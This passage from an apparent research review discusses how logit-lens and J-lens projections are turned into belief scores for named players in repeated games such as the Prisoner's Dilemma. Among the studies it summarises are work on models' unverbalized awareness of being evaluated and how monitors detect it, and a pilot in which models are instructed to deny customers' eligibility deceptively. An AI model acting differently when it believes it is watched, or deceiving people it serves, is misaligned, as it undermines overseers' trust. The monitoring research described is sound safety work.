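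<!-- Note for the editor: S1 is not used. The tool's refusal ("not to be used", do not look for it elsewhere) reads as covering the paper itself, so everything on Gurnee et al. comes from S2, S3 and S4; their model names, layer ranges and scores are therefore missing. The 0.73 to 0.02 head-ranking figure is left out because it was not in the part of S4 that was read. -->

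## How is the projection turned into a score for one named agent?

Projecting every hidden state of a 1,000-token prompt in the 48-layer model that Das and Dube used would give about 7.3 billion token scores. A belief score for Ana is a single number that leaves out almost all of them. The score depends on the choice of prompt, token position, layers and words to count, and on the rule that combines the words' scores. The studies in this section made these choices for other purposes, such as reading whether a customer is owed a refund. None scored several named agents with known frequencies.

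### The prompt

A hidden state depends only on the text up to its position, so it has to be read after Ana's history, not at her name in the first line of the log. One solution is to add a neutral line after the log, such as "The next player is Ana", and read the hidden state at her name in that line.

The researcher also needs something to compare the reading with. *Contrastive Projection* (2026) describes a method that subtracts one prompt's logit-lens scores from another's, and its examples show how much the result depends on what the prompts share. One example used "The capital of Japan is" and "The currency of Japan is". At the final "is", the likely next words differ, and the subtraction gave capital cities on one side and "yen", "dollar" and "yuan" on the other. At "Japan", both prompts continue with "is", so the next-word predictions largely cancelled out and the difference reflected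 the relation in each prompt. Another example contrasted reading a novel with watching a lecture. The prompts had different words at the position where the scores were taken, and in later layers the difference gave words such as "readers" and "video".

If we subtract Cleo's scores from Ana's, the difference will partly reflect the names themselves. A cleaner comparison keeps the name and changes the history, so that one log has Ana cooperating in 80% of rounds and another has her cooperating in 20%. Both prompts then have the same word at the read position and probably the same next word. With three players, pairing every name with every history takes nine prompts and lets the researcher separate the effect of the history from the effect of the name.

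### The token position

To get "cooperate" or "defect" from a logit lens, the researcher has to read the hidden state at a position where one of those words could come next, such as the end of "Ana will choose to". But the model's ordinary output already gives a probability for each word there, so the projection only adds information about how the prediction formed in earlier layers. The J-lens also counts effects on later words, so it is better suited to reading at the agent's name. Adding a question such as "Will Ana cooperate or defect?" and reading there makes the answer words likely, but it changes the model's input.

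Position alone can matter a great deal. Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues (2026), in *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, trained a 27-billion-parameter Qwen model to put a section sign (§) in its reply whenever it took a prompt to be a test. They then checked whether J-lens scores for test-related words could predict which replies would contain the sign. They measured success by AUC (the same measure as AUROC in the prompt-injection tests), which is how often a random prompt whose reply has the sign outscores a random one whose reply doesn't (0.5 is chance).

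The choice of token position can reverse the direction of a score. On real user conversations, one readout had an AUC of 0.82 at the last token before the model began to reason. With the same words and layers, the AUC was 0.24 at the first token of the user's message, where prompts with the sign usually scored lower than prompts without it.

The best position to read may not be a meaningful word. *The Elephant in the Question* (2026) applied text lenses to models that produce both text and images. For one of the models, the logit lens and the J-lens found the name of the relevant object in most questions, but only at the best later token, which was usually part of the chat formatting. Picking the best token after seeing the results makes a method look better than it is, so the position for Ana should be chosen using a separate set of prompts.

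### Trait words at a name, or names at a trait question

The researcher can also score the names "Ana", "Ben" and "Cleo" at the end of "The player most likely to defect is", instead of scoring "cooperate" and "defect" at "Ana". The names are then candidates for the next word, so even the logit lens is suitable.

Reading names at a question can rank the players, but estimating a player's rate of defection requires reading trait words at that player's name. Probabilities over three names must add up to 100%, while the players' defection rates (20%, 50% and 80%) add up to 150%. A model with high confidence in the ranking could give Cleo nearly 100%, while one that divided its probability in proportion to the rates would give Ana 13%, Ben 33% and Cleo 53%. Neither result recovers Cleo's 80%. If all three players defected equally often, each name would get about a third whether the shared rate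 was 80% or 20%.

The two directions also have different biases. At Ana's name, a general bias toward the word "cooperate" raises every player's score, so it mostly cancels out when the researcher compares players. At the question, a common name or the last name mentioned in the log may score higher on any trait. The researcher can easily check for this by also using the opposite question, "The player most likely to cooperate is". If Ana ranks first on both questions, her score probably reflects a bias toward her name.

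### The layers

Gurnee and colleagues found that J-lens readouts are noisy in roughly the first third of a model and switch to the predicted next word in the last few layers, so a J-lens score for Ana should come from the layers between. Donnelly and colleagues averaged over layers 24 to 58 of their 64-layer model, a range they took from Gurnee and colleagues' work so that their own labels could not influence it. *The Latin Substrate* (2026), a study of how models choose between writing systems, used the logit lens and kept only the last ten layers because earlier readouts can be poorly calibrated. In a 64-layer model, the two ranges would share only five layers.

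The results can differ sharply between ranges of layers. Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, added vectors for particular concepts to the hidden states of two large open models, then asked the models whether they detected an injected thought. They applied the logit lens to trials in which the models answered no. In the middle layers, the ratio of the probability of "yes" to that of "no" was often 10 to 1,000 times higher than in runs without an injection, but late layers suppressed this increase. A reading from the middle layers would suggest that the models had detected something, even though their final output denied it. Averaging over all layers would obscure this difference.

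A model could similarly predict that Ana will cooperate while it prepares to write something else. The score is therefore worth plotting layer by layer before it is averaged.

### The words

"Cooperate" and "defect" are opposites in this game, but "defect" also means a flaw, so its score could rise in a log that mentions faulty goods. Tokenizers also often give separate tokens to a word with a leading space, the same word without it, and a capitalised version. Donnelly and colleagues' smallest list contained only "evaluation" with a leading space, and they built two larger lists by adding the other forms.

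The usual way to combine the forms is to add their probabilities. In terms of logits, a group of forms with logits $z_1, \dots, z_n$ has the score

$$z_{\text{group}} = \ln\left(e^{z_1} + \dots + e^{z_n}\right)$$

Adding the probabilities of a word's forms favors the action with the longer list. Suppose the researcher counts four forms of "cooperate" and one of "defect", and all five have the same logit. The group scores then differ by $\ln 4 \approx 1.39$, which corresponds to an 80% probability of cooperation even when the model has no information about the player. Using the same number of forms for each action, or averaging the probabilities instead of adding them, avoids most of this bias.

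Late layers can also raise a word's score because of its spelling. *Sparse Readout Prism* (2026) broke down logit-lens scores in a Ministral model whose top word changed from "city" to "Paris" across layers. When "Paris" first took the lead, the features supporting it included ones for France and major cities. A feature for the spelling "par" became prominent later. The score for "cooperate" might similarly rise in late layers because of a feature for words beginning with "co".

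Readouts from multilingual models also contain translations, such as the Chinese tokens in Qwen's. *The Latin Substrate* also found fragments of romanised words (words from another script spelled in Latin letters). An English-only list would miss all of these. Translations can also remove an ambiguity, since Chinese normally uses different words for betraying a partner and for a flaw in a product. But they need the same matching as spelling variants, or a language with more single-token words for one trait than for another will bias the score.

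### Names that span several tokens

A tokenizer may keep "Ana" whole and split a rarer name such as "Anneliese" into pieces. A researcher reading trait words at a split name needs to use the hidden state at the last piece, the only one that can contain information from all the pieces. Even there, the model needs several layers to combine them. *From Tokens to Words* (2024) artificially split ordinary words, for example "cats" into "ca" and "ts". The rate at which the logit lens recovered the whole word rose after the fourth layer, peaked around layers 16 and 17, and then dropped. At an early layer, a split name may therefore score differently from "Ana" for reasons unrelated to the player.

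If the researcher is reading names at a question, the lens has no score for a whole name that is split into several tokens. *The Elephant in the Question* instead used the first token of each spelling and took the highest-ranked one. It had to leave out one pair of names because both started with the same token. "Marcus" and "Martha" could cause the same problem in a game log.

Gong, Huang and Wang (2026), in *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs*, measured how much this shortcut loses. They took 500 words that were single tokens in all five of their models and split each in two, such as "airport" into "air" and "port". They then used the pieces' J-lens directions to try to pick out the original word's direction from all 500. With the first piece's direction alone, they identified the right word in 29% to 58% of cases, depending on the model. With the average of the two directions, they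 identified it in 23% to 67%. An average also ignores order, so "black hole" and "hole black" get the same vector.

Their alternative, Concept Lens, puts the whole phrase into a fixed prompt with an instruction to remember it, followed by an unrelated sentence about Paris. The researchers read the hidden states over that sentence, subtract what those positions usually contain, and treat the remainder as the direction for the phrase. In the test with split words, this identified the right word in at least 98% of cases.

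In a harder test, the models read 2,400 prompts that only hinted at a multi-token concept. The method ranked the concept among the top ten for 23% to 62% of the prompts, depending on the model and the lens. When the researchers supplied the correct candidate, the figures rose to between 80% and 99%, so most of the failures came from the step that generates candidates. Someone studying Ana, Ben and Cleo already has the list of candidates, so the higher figures are more relevant, although the tests did not ask which player had a given trait. A simpler option is to rename the players so that each name is a single token in the model under study.

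### The rule that reduces many scores to one

Suppose the researcher has chosen a layer and one form of each word, and the logits at Ana's name are 4.1 for "cooperate" and 2.7 for "defect".

| Rule | Result for Ana | What the result leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Presence in the top $k$ tokens | yes or no for each word, depending on its rank | how far apart the two words are |
| Logit difference | $4.1 - 2.7 = 1.4$ | how likely either word is |
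| Softmax over the two words | $1/(1 + e^{-1.4}) = 0.80$ | how likely either word is |

Whether a word passes the top-$k$ rule depends on the scores of every other token in the vocabulary. If "cooperate" ranks eighth and "defect" thirtieth, only "cooperate" passes a top-ten rule. If three unrelated words move above "cooperate", neither passes, even though nothing about Ana has changed. The rule also becomes more lenient with each extra layer searched. Gong and colleagues counted a success if the concept reached the top ten at any layer in a chosen band, so they also calculated how often a random ordering would pass the same test. Top-$k$ lists are useful for finding out which words appear when the researcher doesn't yet know what to look for, but they are a poor basis for estimating a rate.

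A logit difference cancels anything that raises both words equally, such as the general subject of cooperation games. With two words, the restricted softmax carries the same information on a scale from 0 to 1. It can mislead, however, because it hides how little probability the two words have in the full readout. If the full readout gives "cooperate" 0.4% and "defect" 0.1%, the restricted softmax still gives "cooperate" 80%, even though 99.5% of the probability is on other words. Reporting the two words' combined probability, here 0.5%, alongside the score would reveal this. As in the earlier three-word example, the score matches Ana's true rate only because of the numbers chosen.

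### Subtracting the score for the name alone

If the researcher removes the log and reads the same line, "The next player is Ana", the logit difference is 0.9, so "cooperate" scores higher even without a record of Ana's actions. Subtracting this baseline from 1.4 leaves 0.5, which corresponds to a probability of 0.62.

The subtraction assumes that the name adds the same 0.9 to the difference with or without the log. That is reasonable if the 0.9 is a fixed quirk of the readout, such as a general preference for "cooperate" over "defect", but less so if the model starts with an expectation about players called Ana and revises it as evidence comes in. A reader who began at 71% (the probability for a difference of 0.9), and gave that guess as much weight as ten rounds of play, would expect 78% after seeing Ana cooperate in 32 of 40 rounds. After a few hundred rounds at the same rate, the estimate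 would be very close to 80% whatever her name was. The subtraction would then lower a correct estimate of 0.80 to 0.62.

Even when the contributions do add up, 0.62 is what a reader with no initial leaning would expect of Ana from the log alone, not what the model expects of her. If the model starts with a favourable view of her and still holds it, the uncorrected 0.80 is closer to its expectation.

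Normalisation causes a further problem. In the J-lens, the logit difference equals

$$\frac{\langle v_{\text{cooperate}} - v_{\text{defect}},\, h\rangle}{r}$$

where $v$ is the direction in the hidden state that favours each word, the angle brackets stand for a dot product, and $r$ is the number by which normalisation divides the vector. Suppose the name contributes 1.8 to the top of this fraction and the log contributes 1.0. If $r$ is 2 in both prompts, the differences are 0.9 and 1.4, as in the example. If reading the log raises $r$ to 2.5, the same contributions give 1.12, and the subtraction leaves 0.22 instead of 0.5.

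It is safer to compare Ana's cooperative log with an equally long log in which she mostly defects than with a prompt that has no history, because both logs contain evidence and use the same name. This comparison still assumes that the name has the same effect under both histories.

Lederman and Mahowald used a baseline of the same kind. Dividing one ratio of probabilities by another is the same as subtracting logit differences, so their 10- to 1,000-fold increase corresponds to a rise of 2.3 to 6.9 in the logit difference. They also asked unrelated questions whose answer was clearly no. The injection lowered the ratio for these, so a general drift towards "yes" could not explain the result. A similar check for Ana is to read the same two words at Ben's name. If "cooperate" leads by 1.4 there too, the score isn't specific to her.

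### One customer, read at three positions

*Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (August 2026) included a pilot that used most of this method. In 16 pairs of short scenarios, a model read a company policy and a customer's record, then answered whether the customer was entitled to something such as a refund. One customer in each pair was entitled and the other was not. The score was the J-lens logit for "yes" minus the logit for "no", averaged over layers from about 50% to 90% of the model's depth. The researchers measured it at the part of the record that determined whether the customer was entitled, at the end of the customer's question, and at the first token of the answer.

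For entitled customers, an honest instruction and an instruction to deny eligibility gave similar scores at the end of the question in both models. At the answer, the instruction to deny eligibility gave a lower score. The 27-billion-parameter Qwen model also distinguished entitled customers from the others at the end of the question, even when told to lie. This pattern was weaker in the 8-billion-parameter Llama model.

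Measuring the score only at the answer would have shown the same drop in both models and missed the difference between them. The score is also harder to interpret there, because the model is choosing between "yes" and "no". A model that follows an instruction to say no should have a lower yes-minus-no score at that point, whatever it takes the facts to be. The paper warns against treating the score as a direct measure of belief or intent. Its experiment is also only a related test for our purposes, since the customer's record states the relevant fact outright.

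### Two word lists for the same hidden states

In November 2026, Donnelly and colleagues tested the effect of changing the words. One of their readouts followed a method published by Anthropic, scoring "fictional" and "simulation" against 100 unrelated control words, such as "recipe", "bicycle" and "guitar". Another scored more than 40 forms related to testing, including "benchmark", "graded" and "hypothetical", against 23 related to ordinary use, including "customer", "production" and "genuine". Both used the same layers and the last token before the model began to reason.

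| Test prompts | AUC, published words | AUC, extended lists |
|---|---|---|
| WildChat (real user conversations) | 0.676 | 0.821 |
| BBH (reasoning problems) | 0.542 | 0.777 |
| EvalAwareBench (harmful requests, most with cues that suggest a test) | 0.519 | 0.657 |
| Triggers (agent tasks with placeholder details) | 0.446 | 0.516 |
| Median | 0.531 | 0.717 |

A researcher using the published words would probably conclude that the J-lens could hardly detect whether the model took a prompt to be a test. But the extended lists give a moderately useful signal from the same hidden states on three of the four sets.

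The comparison doesn't isolate the choice of test-related words, because the two readouts also subtract different things. The extended readout was the best of 22 the researchers tried, so part of its lead may be luck. On BBH, whether a prompt began with "Answer" or "Make" predicted the section sign with an AUC of 0.973, so a lens could do well there by detecting the prompt's format. Donnelly and colleagues concluded that none of the methods they tested was reliable.

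AUC also depends only on the order of the scores. Adding the same constant to every score, or converting a logit difference into a two-way probability, does not change it. The extended lists contain twice as many testing forms as ordinary-use forms, which could shift every score towards "test" without affecting the AUC. For Ana, a similar imbalance would change the estimated rate of cooperation, even if the ranking of the three players stayed correct.

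## What have projections shown about opponents in repeated games?

The published experiments closest to Ana's log use the iterated Prisoner's Dilemma, in which the same two players play each other repeatedly. Das and Dube studied the game with Chaipat Tirapongprasert, who ran the experiments. In their version, each player gets 3 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, that player gets 5 points and the other gets none.

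When a game is repeated, a model needs some estimate of its opponent's strategy to score well. If the opponent always cooperates, defecting earns the model 5 points a round instead of 3. But if the opponent copies the model's previous move, defecting earns 5 points once and then 1 point a round for as long as the model keeps defecting.

### Five opponents and ten visible rounds

The model was DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, an open model that writes out its reasoning before choosing a move. It played 250 games of 30 rounds each, with 50 games against each of five fixed strategies.

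| Label | How the opponent plays |
|---|---|
| ALLC | always cooperates |
| ALLD | always defects |
| RANDOM | cooperates with a probability of 50% in every round |
| TFT (tit for tat) | cooperates first, then copies the model's previous move |
| GRIM | cooperates until the model defects once, then defects for the rest of the game |

Each round's prompt gave the payoffs, the moves from up to ten previous rounds, and the 70% chance that the game would continue. It labelled the other player only "Opponent" and gave no hint of a strategy. Three of the opponents' cooperation rates were known in advance (100%, 0% and 50%), while those of TFT and GRIM depended on the model's moves.

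Of the study's two measurements, only the J-lens readouts are projections from intermediate layers. The probabilities for the five strategies come from the model's final-layer answers to the multiple-choice question described earlier. The J-lens readouts are lists of words, obtained without that question.

### Picking the strategy from a list

| Opponent | Correct strategy, before reasoning | Correct strategy, after reasoning | Probability of best move, before | Probability of best move, after |
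|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALLC | 1.7% | 87.8% | 27.1% | 83.3% |
| ALLD | 90.6% | 96.0% | 34.2% | 93.6% |
| RANDOM | 0.0% | 26.1% | 32.0% | 86.8% |
| GRIM | 9.7% | 20.7% | 40.7% | 87.9% |
| TFT | 49.3% | 51.4% | 71.3% | 35.2% |

Accuracy averaged over the five opponents rose from 30% before reasoning to 56% after it. Guessing among five options would be right 20% of the time.

The 90.6% for ALLD before any reasoning probably overstates how well the model had recognised that opponent. The readout almost never picked ALLC or RANDOM at that stage, so it may have leaned towards ALLD whatever the log contained. The moves also suggest that the model had not yet distinguished its opponents. The best reply to ALLC, ALLD and RANDOM is to defect, and the best reply to TFT is to cooperate, so the table implies that the model initially gave cooperating a probability of 66% to 73% against all four. Reasoning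 made it more likely to defect against each opponent, including TFT, against which its probability of defecting reached 65%.

Good play is weak evidence that a model understands its opponent. Against RANDOM, the model ended with 87% on the best move, although it had correctly identified the opponent's strategy in only 26% of rounds. Defecting is a safe choice for a player who doesn't know its opponent's strategy.

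Sentence-by-sentence readings give a better idea of how the model reached its answers. In round 14 of one game against ALLC, the model's first ten sentences mostly repeated the prompt. The probability of ALLC rose when the model wrote that the opponent had cooperated in almost all rounds, then fluctuated while the model rechecked the log. It settled around the 34th sentence, where the model noted that the opponent had cooperated regardless of what the model chose. About five sentences later, the probability of defecting jumped.

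Across all the games, the opponent probabilities reached their final values after a median of 29% of the reasoning against ALLD, 40% against ALLC, 67% against RANDOM, 82% against GRIM and 88% against TFT. The model's move settled at a median of 98%. For every opponent, changes in the opponent probabilities predicted later changes in the move better than changes in the move predicted later changes in the opponent probabilities. This is consistent with the model's view of its opponent shaping its move, but the same pattern could also arise if the model tends to write about the opponent before payoffs.

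More reasoning sometimes led the model away from the right strategy. In round 10 of one game against TFT, the probability of TFT was close to 100% from about the 50th sentence to the 67th, when the model revisited its own defection from round 3. By the 75th sentence the probability had dropped to almost nothing, and it stayed there. In 94.6% of all the TFT rounds that ended with the wrong strategy, TFT had been favoured at some earlier point. This figure is high partly because the probability was read after every sentence, which gave it many chances to fluctuate in favour of TFT at least once, even if the model never settled on it.

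### When a low score is the right score

GRIM had the lowest accuracy after reasoning, but in many of its rounds it could not be distinguished from ALLC or TFT. All three cooperate every round until the model defects, so their logs are identical up to that point, and longer reasoning or a better lens would not help.

| The ten visible rounds | Strategies that fit |
|---|---|
| Both players always cooperated | ALLC, TFT, GRIM |
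| The model always defected and the opponent always cooperated | ALLC |
| Both players always defected | ALLD, TFT, GRIM |

The last row applies only if the opening rounds are no longer visible, because TFT and GRIM both start by cooperating. RANDOM could produce any of these logs, but it has only a 1 in 1,024 chance of producing any particular series of ten moves.

After ten rounds of mutual cooperation, an ideal observer who started with all five strategies equally likely would give GRIM a probability of about a third. A readout of 95% would therefore be a mistake, even though GRIM was the true label. In the experiment, the mean probability for GRIM stayed between 18% and 29% in each ten-round stretch of the game. Das and Dube acknowledge that several strategies can look the same in a truncated log and do not count every low probability as an error.

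How much the model can learn about its opponent depends on its own moves. If it defects against ALLC and the opponent keeps cooperating, the opponent cannot be TFT or GRIM. This helps explain why the mean probability for ALLC rose from 65% in the first ten rounds to 98% in the next ten and 100% in the last ten, while the model's probability of defecting rose from 60% to 98%.

Defecting against TFT has the opposite effect. TFT defects in return, the log fills with mutual defection, and the opponent starts to look like ALLD, which makes further defection look sensible. The mean probability for TFT fell from 56% in the first ten rounds to 43% in the last ten. A single cooperative move would have helped the model tell the two strategies apart, because TFT cooperates in return in the next round and ALLD doesn't.

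RANDOM is different because a careful reader could nearly always identify it from the log by round 11. Ten random moves fit one of the other four strategies in fewer than one log in 200. The mean probability was 8% in the first ten rounds, 30% in the next ten and 39% in the last ten. The paper describes all three values as below chance, but chance with five options is 20%, so only the first is. The other two are still far below what the log supports.

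### Words that surfaced in the J-lens

The researchers recorded the J-lens's top 20 tokens at each position in the reasoning and looked for words from seven families. They divided each round's reasoning into 40 equal parts and counted the parts in which each family appeared. A rate of 25% means that a family appeared, on average, in 10 of the 40 parts of a round.

Most families of words followed a similar course through the reasoning whoever the opponent was. Words such as "vulnerable" and "sucker" tended to appear early, while words for risk, confusion and permanence became more common later. Two families varied more with the opponent.

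| Opponent | "Exploited" words | "Punitive" words |
|---|---|---|
| ALLC | 22.7% | 59.4% |
| ALLD | 13.9% | 55.8% |
| RANDOM | 25.4% | 74.2% |
| GRIM | between the ALLD and ALLC rates | 68.4% |
| TFT | between the ALLD and ALLC rates | 70.4% |

The "exploited" family consists of "exploit", "exploiting", "exploited" and "exploitation". The "punitive" family contains forms of "punish" and "retaliate", along with "vengeance". In a statistical test, the rates for both families differed significantly between opponents (p < 0.001). But the test treated rounds as independent, and neighbouring rounds of the same game can share nine of their ten visible rounds, so the evidence is weaker than the p-value suggests.

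Das and Dube attribute the low "exploited" rate against ALLD to mutual defection, which leaves no one to exploit, and the higher rates against ALLC and RANDOM to how easy those opponents are to exploit. This is plausible, but the word "exploit" doesn't show who is exploiting whom. It could reflect a view of ALLC as an easy victim, a view of TFT as a threat, or the model's plan for its own next move.

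The "punitive" rates are harder to interpret as a view of the opponent. RANDOM had the highest rate, yet it never punishes anyone, because its moves don't depend on what the model does. GRIM, which never forgives a defection, had a lower rate. The paper suggests that unpredictable play provokes thoughts of punishment. If so, the words reflect the model's hypothesis that its opponent was punishing it, which was false for RANDOM.

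Much of this vocabulary did not appear in the written reasoning. The "exploited" family appeared in the J-lens but not in the text in 73.9% of rounds, and the "punitive" family did so in 70.6%. The figure was 96.9% for a family of words that seem to cast the model as a victim ("selfish", "vulnerable", "sucker" and "naive"), but only 2.4% for words about reciprocity, including "mutual", "tit" and "tat".

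These percentages don't establish that the model had thoughts about the opponent that it kept out of its reasoning. A model that wrote "taking advantage of me" would count as never having mentioned exploitation. The lists also leave out Chinese, although the lens produced the Chinese words for "retaliate" and "aversion" during the games. Each fortieth of a long piece of reasoning contains many tokens, each with 20 candidates, so a word family has many chances to appear. The study has no rates for unrelated words, which would have shown roughly how many hits were accidental.

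In round 17 of a game against tit for tat (TFT), "exploit", "exploitation" and "exploiting" appeared in the J-lens about 3% of the way through the reasoning, while the model was still going over the history. The model first wrote the word 605 tokens later, when it considered whether the opponent was trying to exploit its behaviour. It had started with the correct idea that the opponent was playing tit for tat, but abandoned it and defected.

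The J-lens takes account of effects on later words, so we would expect an early appearance if the model was already heading towards that idea. But the researchers chose this round as a case study, and a word family that appears in 14% to 25% of the parts of an average round will sometimes appear well before the model first writes a word from it. Removing the "exploit" component from the early hidden state would show whether the later sentence depended on it. Das and Dube suggest a similar experiment, removing whole word families at the point where the model's view of its opponent settles, but have not run it.

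Neither measurement provides a belief score for someone like Ana. The model faced one unnamed opponent at a time, so we can't tell from the study whether a readout would attach a trait to the right player. The multiple-choice probabilities are for strategy labels. For the J-lens, the researchers recorded only whether a word reached the top 20 and did not compare its score with that of an opposite word. The 25.4% rate for "exploited" words is therefore how often such words reached the top 20, not a probability the model assigned.

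### The model's own move uses the same words

*How a Cooperative-Override Circuit Suppresses Nash Play in Large Language Models* (Lekeas and Stamatopoulos, 2026) applies the logit lens to the same game and obtains, at every layer, the probability that the model itself, rather than its opponent, will cooperate. The paper examines why models often depart from Nash equilibrium, a pair of strategies from which neither player can gain by switching alone. In a single round of the Prisoner's Dilemma, the only equilibrium is for both to defect.

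Researchers gave the 32-layer Llama-3-8B-Instruct a history of 5 to 24 rounds and asked for its next move. They applied the logit lens to each layer at the last token of the prompt and took the softmax over "Cooperate" and "Defect". "Defect" was more probable at layers 0 to 23. The probability of "Cooperate" then rose to 0.952 at layer 30 and fell to 0.393 at the final layer.

These values are averages over 50 prompts in which both players had defected in every round. A value of 0.952 would make no sense as a belief about the opponent, who had never cooperated. The prompt asked the model what to do, and the final value is by construction the model's own output restricted to the two action words, so the lens was tracking the move the model was about to make.

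The same hidden states also contained information about the opponent. At every layer, a trained probe could distinguish these prompts, in which the opponent had never cooperated, from prompts in which it always had, with perfect accuracy. Lekeas and Stamatopoulos point out that this was an easy task, because the opponent's moves in the two kinds of history had nothing in common. Still, a lens gave "Cooperate" 95% at a position where the hidden state also clearly encoded the opponent's record of never cooperating.

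In the last ten rounds against ALLC, the strategy that always cooperates, the model in Das and Dube's study gave a mean probability of 100% to its opponent using that strategy and 98% to its own defection. A logit lens applied where the model chooses its move should therefore favour "defect", even though the model expects the opponent to cooperate. Reading that expectation requires a position where the next word would be the opponent's move.

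Even at that position, the score for Ana might follow the model's own past moves rather than hers. Both players had made the same moves throughout the prompts behind the 0.952 figure, so the result is consistent with either explanation. A better test would include one log in which Ana cooperates while the model defects and another in which they swap roles. If the score measures an expectation about Ana, it should follow her moves in both.

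The late rise towards cooperation also depended on the action labels. It appeared in four versions of the game that kept the words "Cooperate" and "Defect", including one with no game name and different payoffs. The probability of the cooperative action peaked between 0.932 and 0.952 in these versions. When Lekeas and Stamatopoulos renamed the actions "Circle" and "Square", the late rise disappeared. The probability peaked at layer 8 and fell to 0.150 by the final layer. Associations with the word "cooperate" can therefore raise its late-layer score, whatever the model expects the other player to do.

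The restricted softmax is a problem here too, because the 0.393 is a share between two words that may both have been unlikely. When Lekeas and Stamatopoulos let the 8-billion-parameter model continue one of these prompts, it wrote "Please respond with your answer", so neither action was its preferred next word. The result also depends on the histories used. An earlier version of the study, with a different draw, reported a peak of about 0.80, although two samples under the newer procedure agreed to within 0.012.

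Larger models showed a similar late rise but ended at different probabilities of cooperating. Llama-3-70B peaked at 0.970 and ended at 0.821. Qwen2.5-72B dipped to 0.131 in its middle layers, rose to 0.970 and ended at 0.589. Lekeas and Stamatopoulos claim that these final values put the models in the same order as their actual play after step-by-step reasoning, but their own results contradict this. They measure play by its distance from equilibrium, which is 0 if both players always defect and 2 if both always cooperate. Llama-3-70B had the most cooperative final readout, but its distance after reasoning was 0.00, which means that it defected in nearly every round.

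The readouts fit better when the models did not reason first. In that condition, the small Llama had a distance of 0.04 and both larger models had 2.00. The action a model is about to take at the end of a prompt is therefore provisional, and a model that reasons first may do the opposite.

There is stronger evidence that the small model's hidden states contain a direction that controls its choice. Lekeas and Stamatopoulos fixed the component of the last token's layer-22 hidden state along one direction. As they raised it through twenty values, the probability of "Cooperate" rose from 0.000 to 0.925 without ever falling. But when they derived the direction again from new prompts, they got a nearly unrelated one that barely changed the choice, so others who repeat the method may also find a direction with little effect.

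### Games with hidden roles

Games with secret roles look more promising because a player has to form views about several named others. No published study of such a game seems to have projected a model's intermediate layers to read what it expects of a named player. *Do LLMs Trust the Accuser or the Accusation?* (2026) comes close in design by tracking how an observing model's beliefs about both the accuser and the accused change after each accusation in Werewolf.

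*Confident at the moment of action* (2026) describes MafiaScope, a tool for studying models as they play Mafia, a similar game. After every public statement, MafiaScope questions a copy of the model and compares its answers with the true roles. The answers never enter the game, so the questioning can't change how the model plays. A researcher could apply a lens at the same points and check its readings against the true roles.

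Researchers who have read hidden states in such games have mostly looked for things other than beliefs about opponents. In *Among Us*, Golechha and Garriga-Alonso (2025) built a game with secret impostors and used trained probes to detect the speaker's own deception. Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu (2026), in *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?*, came closer to studying models' views of other players. One of their games was The Chameleon, in which every player except the chameleon knows a secret word. Each player gives a one-word clue, and then the players vote on who the chameleon is.

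Sobotka and colleagues used trained probes to read a model's view of who the chameleon was. They used projection only for the secret word, comparing hidden states with the model's own embeddings (the vectors that stand for words) of the candidates. Only in this comparison, out of five, did reading hidden states do worse than asking the model. They attribute the result to the method, since no part of the projection was fitted to the task. When they pushed hidden states towards a different secret word, the effect on play was no better than chance. The study also used trained probes in repeated games against opponents with fixed, known action rates, though these games would suit a test of vocabulary projection well.

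The logit lens has done better with a secret word in Taboo. *Towards eliciting latent knowledge from LLMs with mechanistic interpretability* (2025) trained a model to give hints about a word without saying it. The word often had a high probability in the middle-to-late layers. The paper averaged the probabilities over the model's reply and excluded any words the model had written. But the model had learned the secret word in training and needed it to produce its hints. A chameleon has to work out the word from what other players say, which is more like inferring Ana's cooperation rate from her moves.

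Two other studies applied projections to models that had to take other agents into account. *Silent Dissent* (2026) used the logit lens and the J-lens on agents that gave in to a majority, to look for the premise each agent had started with. *Do Chess Explanations Reflect Model Decisions?* (2026) applied the output head at every layer to score a reference chess move, usually the best one. In Llama-3.1-70B, the move's average log-probability rose from −47.59 to −21.46, still a probability of less than one in a billion. Like the "Cooperate" readout in the study of Nash play, this score is for a move the model itself might make. The study did not project the hidden states onto the opponent's possible replies.

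## How closely do readouts match known frequencies?

Before checking a score, a researcher has to decide whether it should match the agent's programmed frequency or the estimate a careful reader would make from the moves the model has seen. If the experimenter programmed Ana to cooperate in 80% of rounds, a score of 0.80 matches her programmed frequency. But the model has only seen a log of her moves, and a careful reader of a short log would usually arrive at a different number.

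### What should Ana's score match?

A readout can be compared with the set frequency, which is the probability of cooperating that the experimenter built into Ana's behaviour, or with the visible frequency, which is the share of cooperative moves in the log that the model read. The two can differ by chance. If a player is programmed to cooperate 80% of the time, only about 30% of ten-round logs will contain exactly eight cooperative moves. If Ana happened to cooperate in six rounds, the visible frequency would be 0.60, and a readout of 0.80 would match the set frequency only by luck.

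The ideal-observer posterior is usually a fairer standard than either, because it asks only what the log supports. It requires a prior, meaning a view of Ana before any evidence. Suppose a reader starts out treating every cooperation rate from 0 to 1 as equally likely. After $k$ cooperative moves in $n$ rounds, Bayes' rule gives a beta distribution over her rate, which *Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian* (2025) also uses as its reference for coin flips. Its mean is

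$$\frac{k+1}{n+2}$$

This is the frequency the reader would have counted with one extra cooperation and one extra defection. It is also the probability that Ana will cooperate in the next round, so it is a natural target for a logit lens applied just before her next move appears in the log.

| Ana's log | Visible frequency | Ideal-observer posterior mean |
|---|---|---|
| 4 cooperations in 5 rounds | 0.80 | 0.71 |
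| 8 in 10 | 0.80 | 0.75 |
| 80 in 100 | 0.80 | 0.79 |
| 1 in 1 | 1.00 | 0.67 |
| 10 in 10 | 1.00 | 0.92 |

After ten rounds, a readout of 0.75 would miss the set frequency by 0.05 even though the model's estimate was exactly right. The table also suggests testing which standard a readout follows by comparing its scores for the two logs of unbroken cooperation. These logs differ by 0.25 in the last column, so a readout that gave both the same score would not reflect the amount of evidence. The logs with four cooperations in five rounds and eight in ten differ by only 0.04, which would be hard to detect.

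An observer whose prior was equivalent to seeing four cooperations and one defection would estimate a 0.80 probability of cooperation after seeing eight cooperations in ten rounds, so a readout of 0.80 is not necessarily a mistake. A single score also omits the spread of the posterior. With a uniform prior, the posterior's standard deviation is 0.12 after ten rounds and 0.04 after a hundred.

### A perfect ranking can come with the wrong rates

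Suppose the logs are long enough for the three standards to agree, and a projection gives Cleo 0.60, Ben 0.65 and Ana 0.70.

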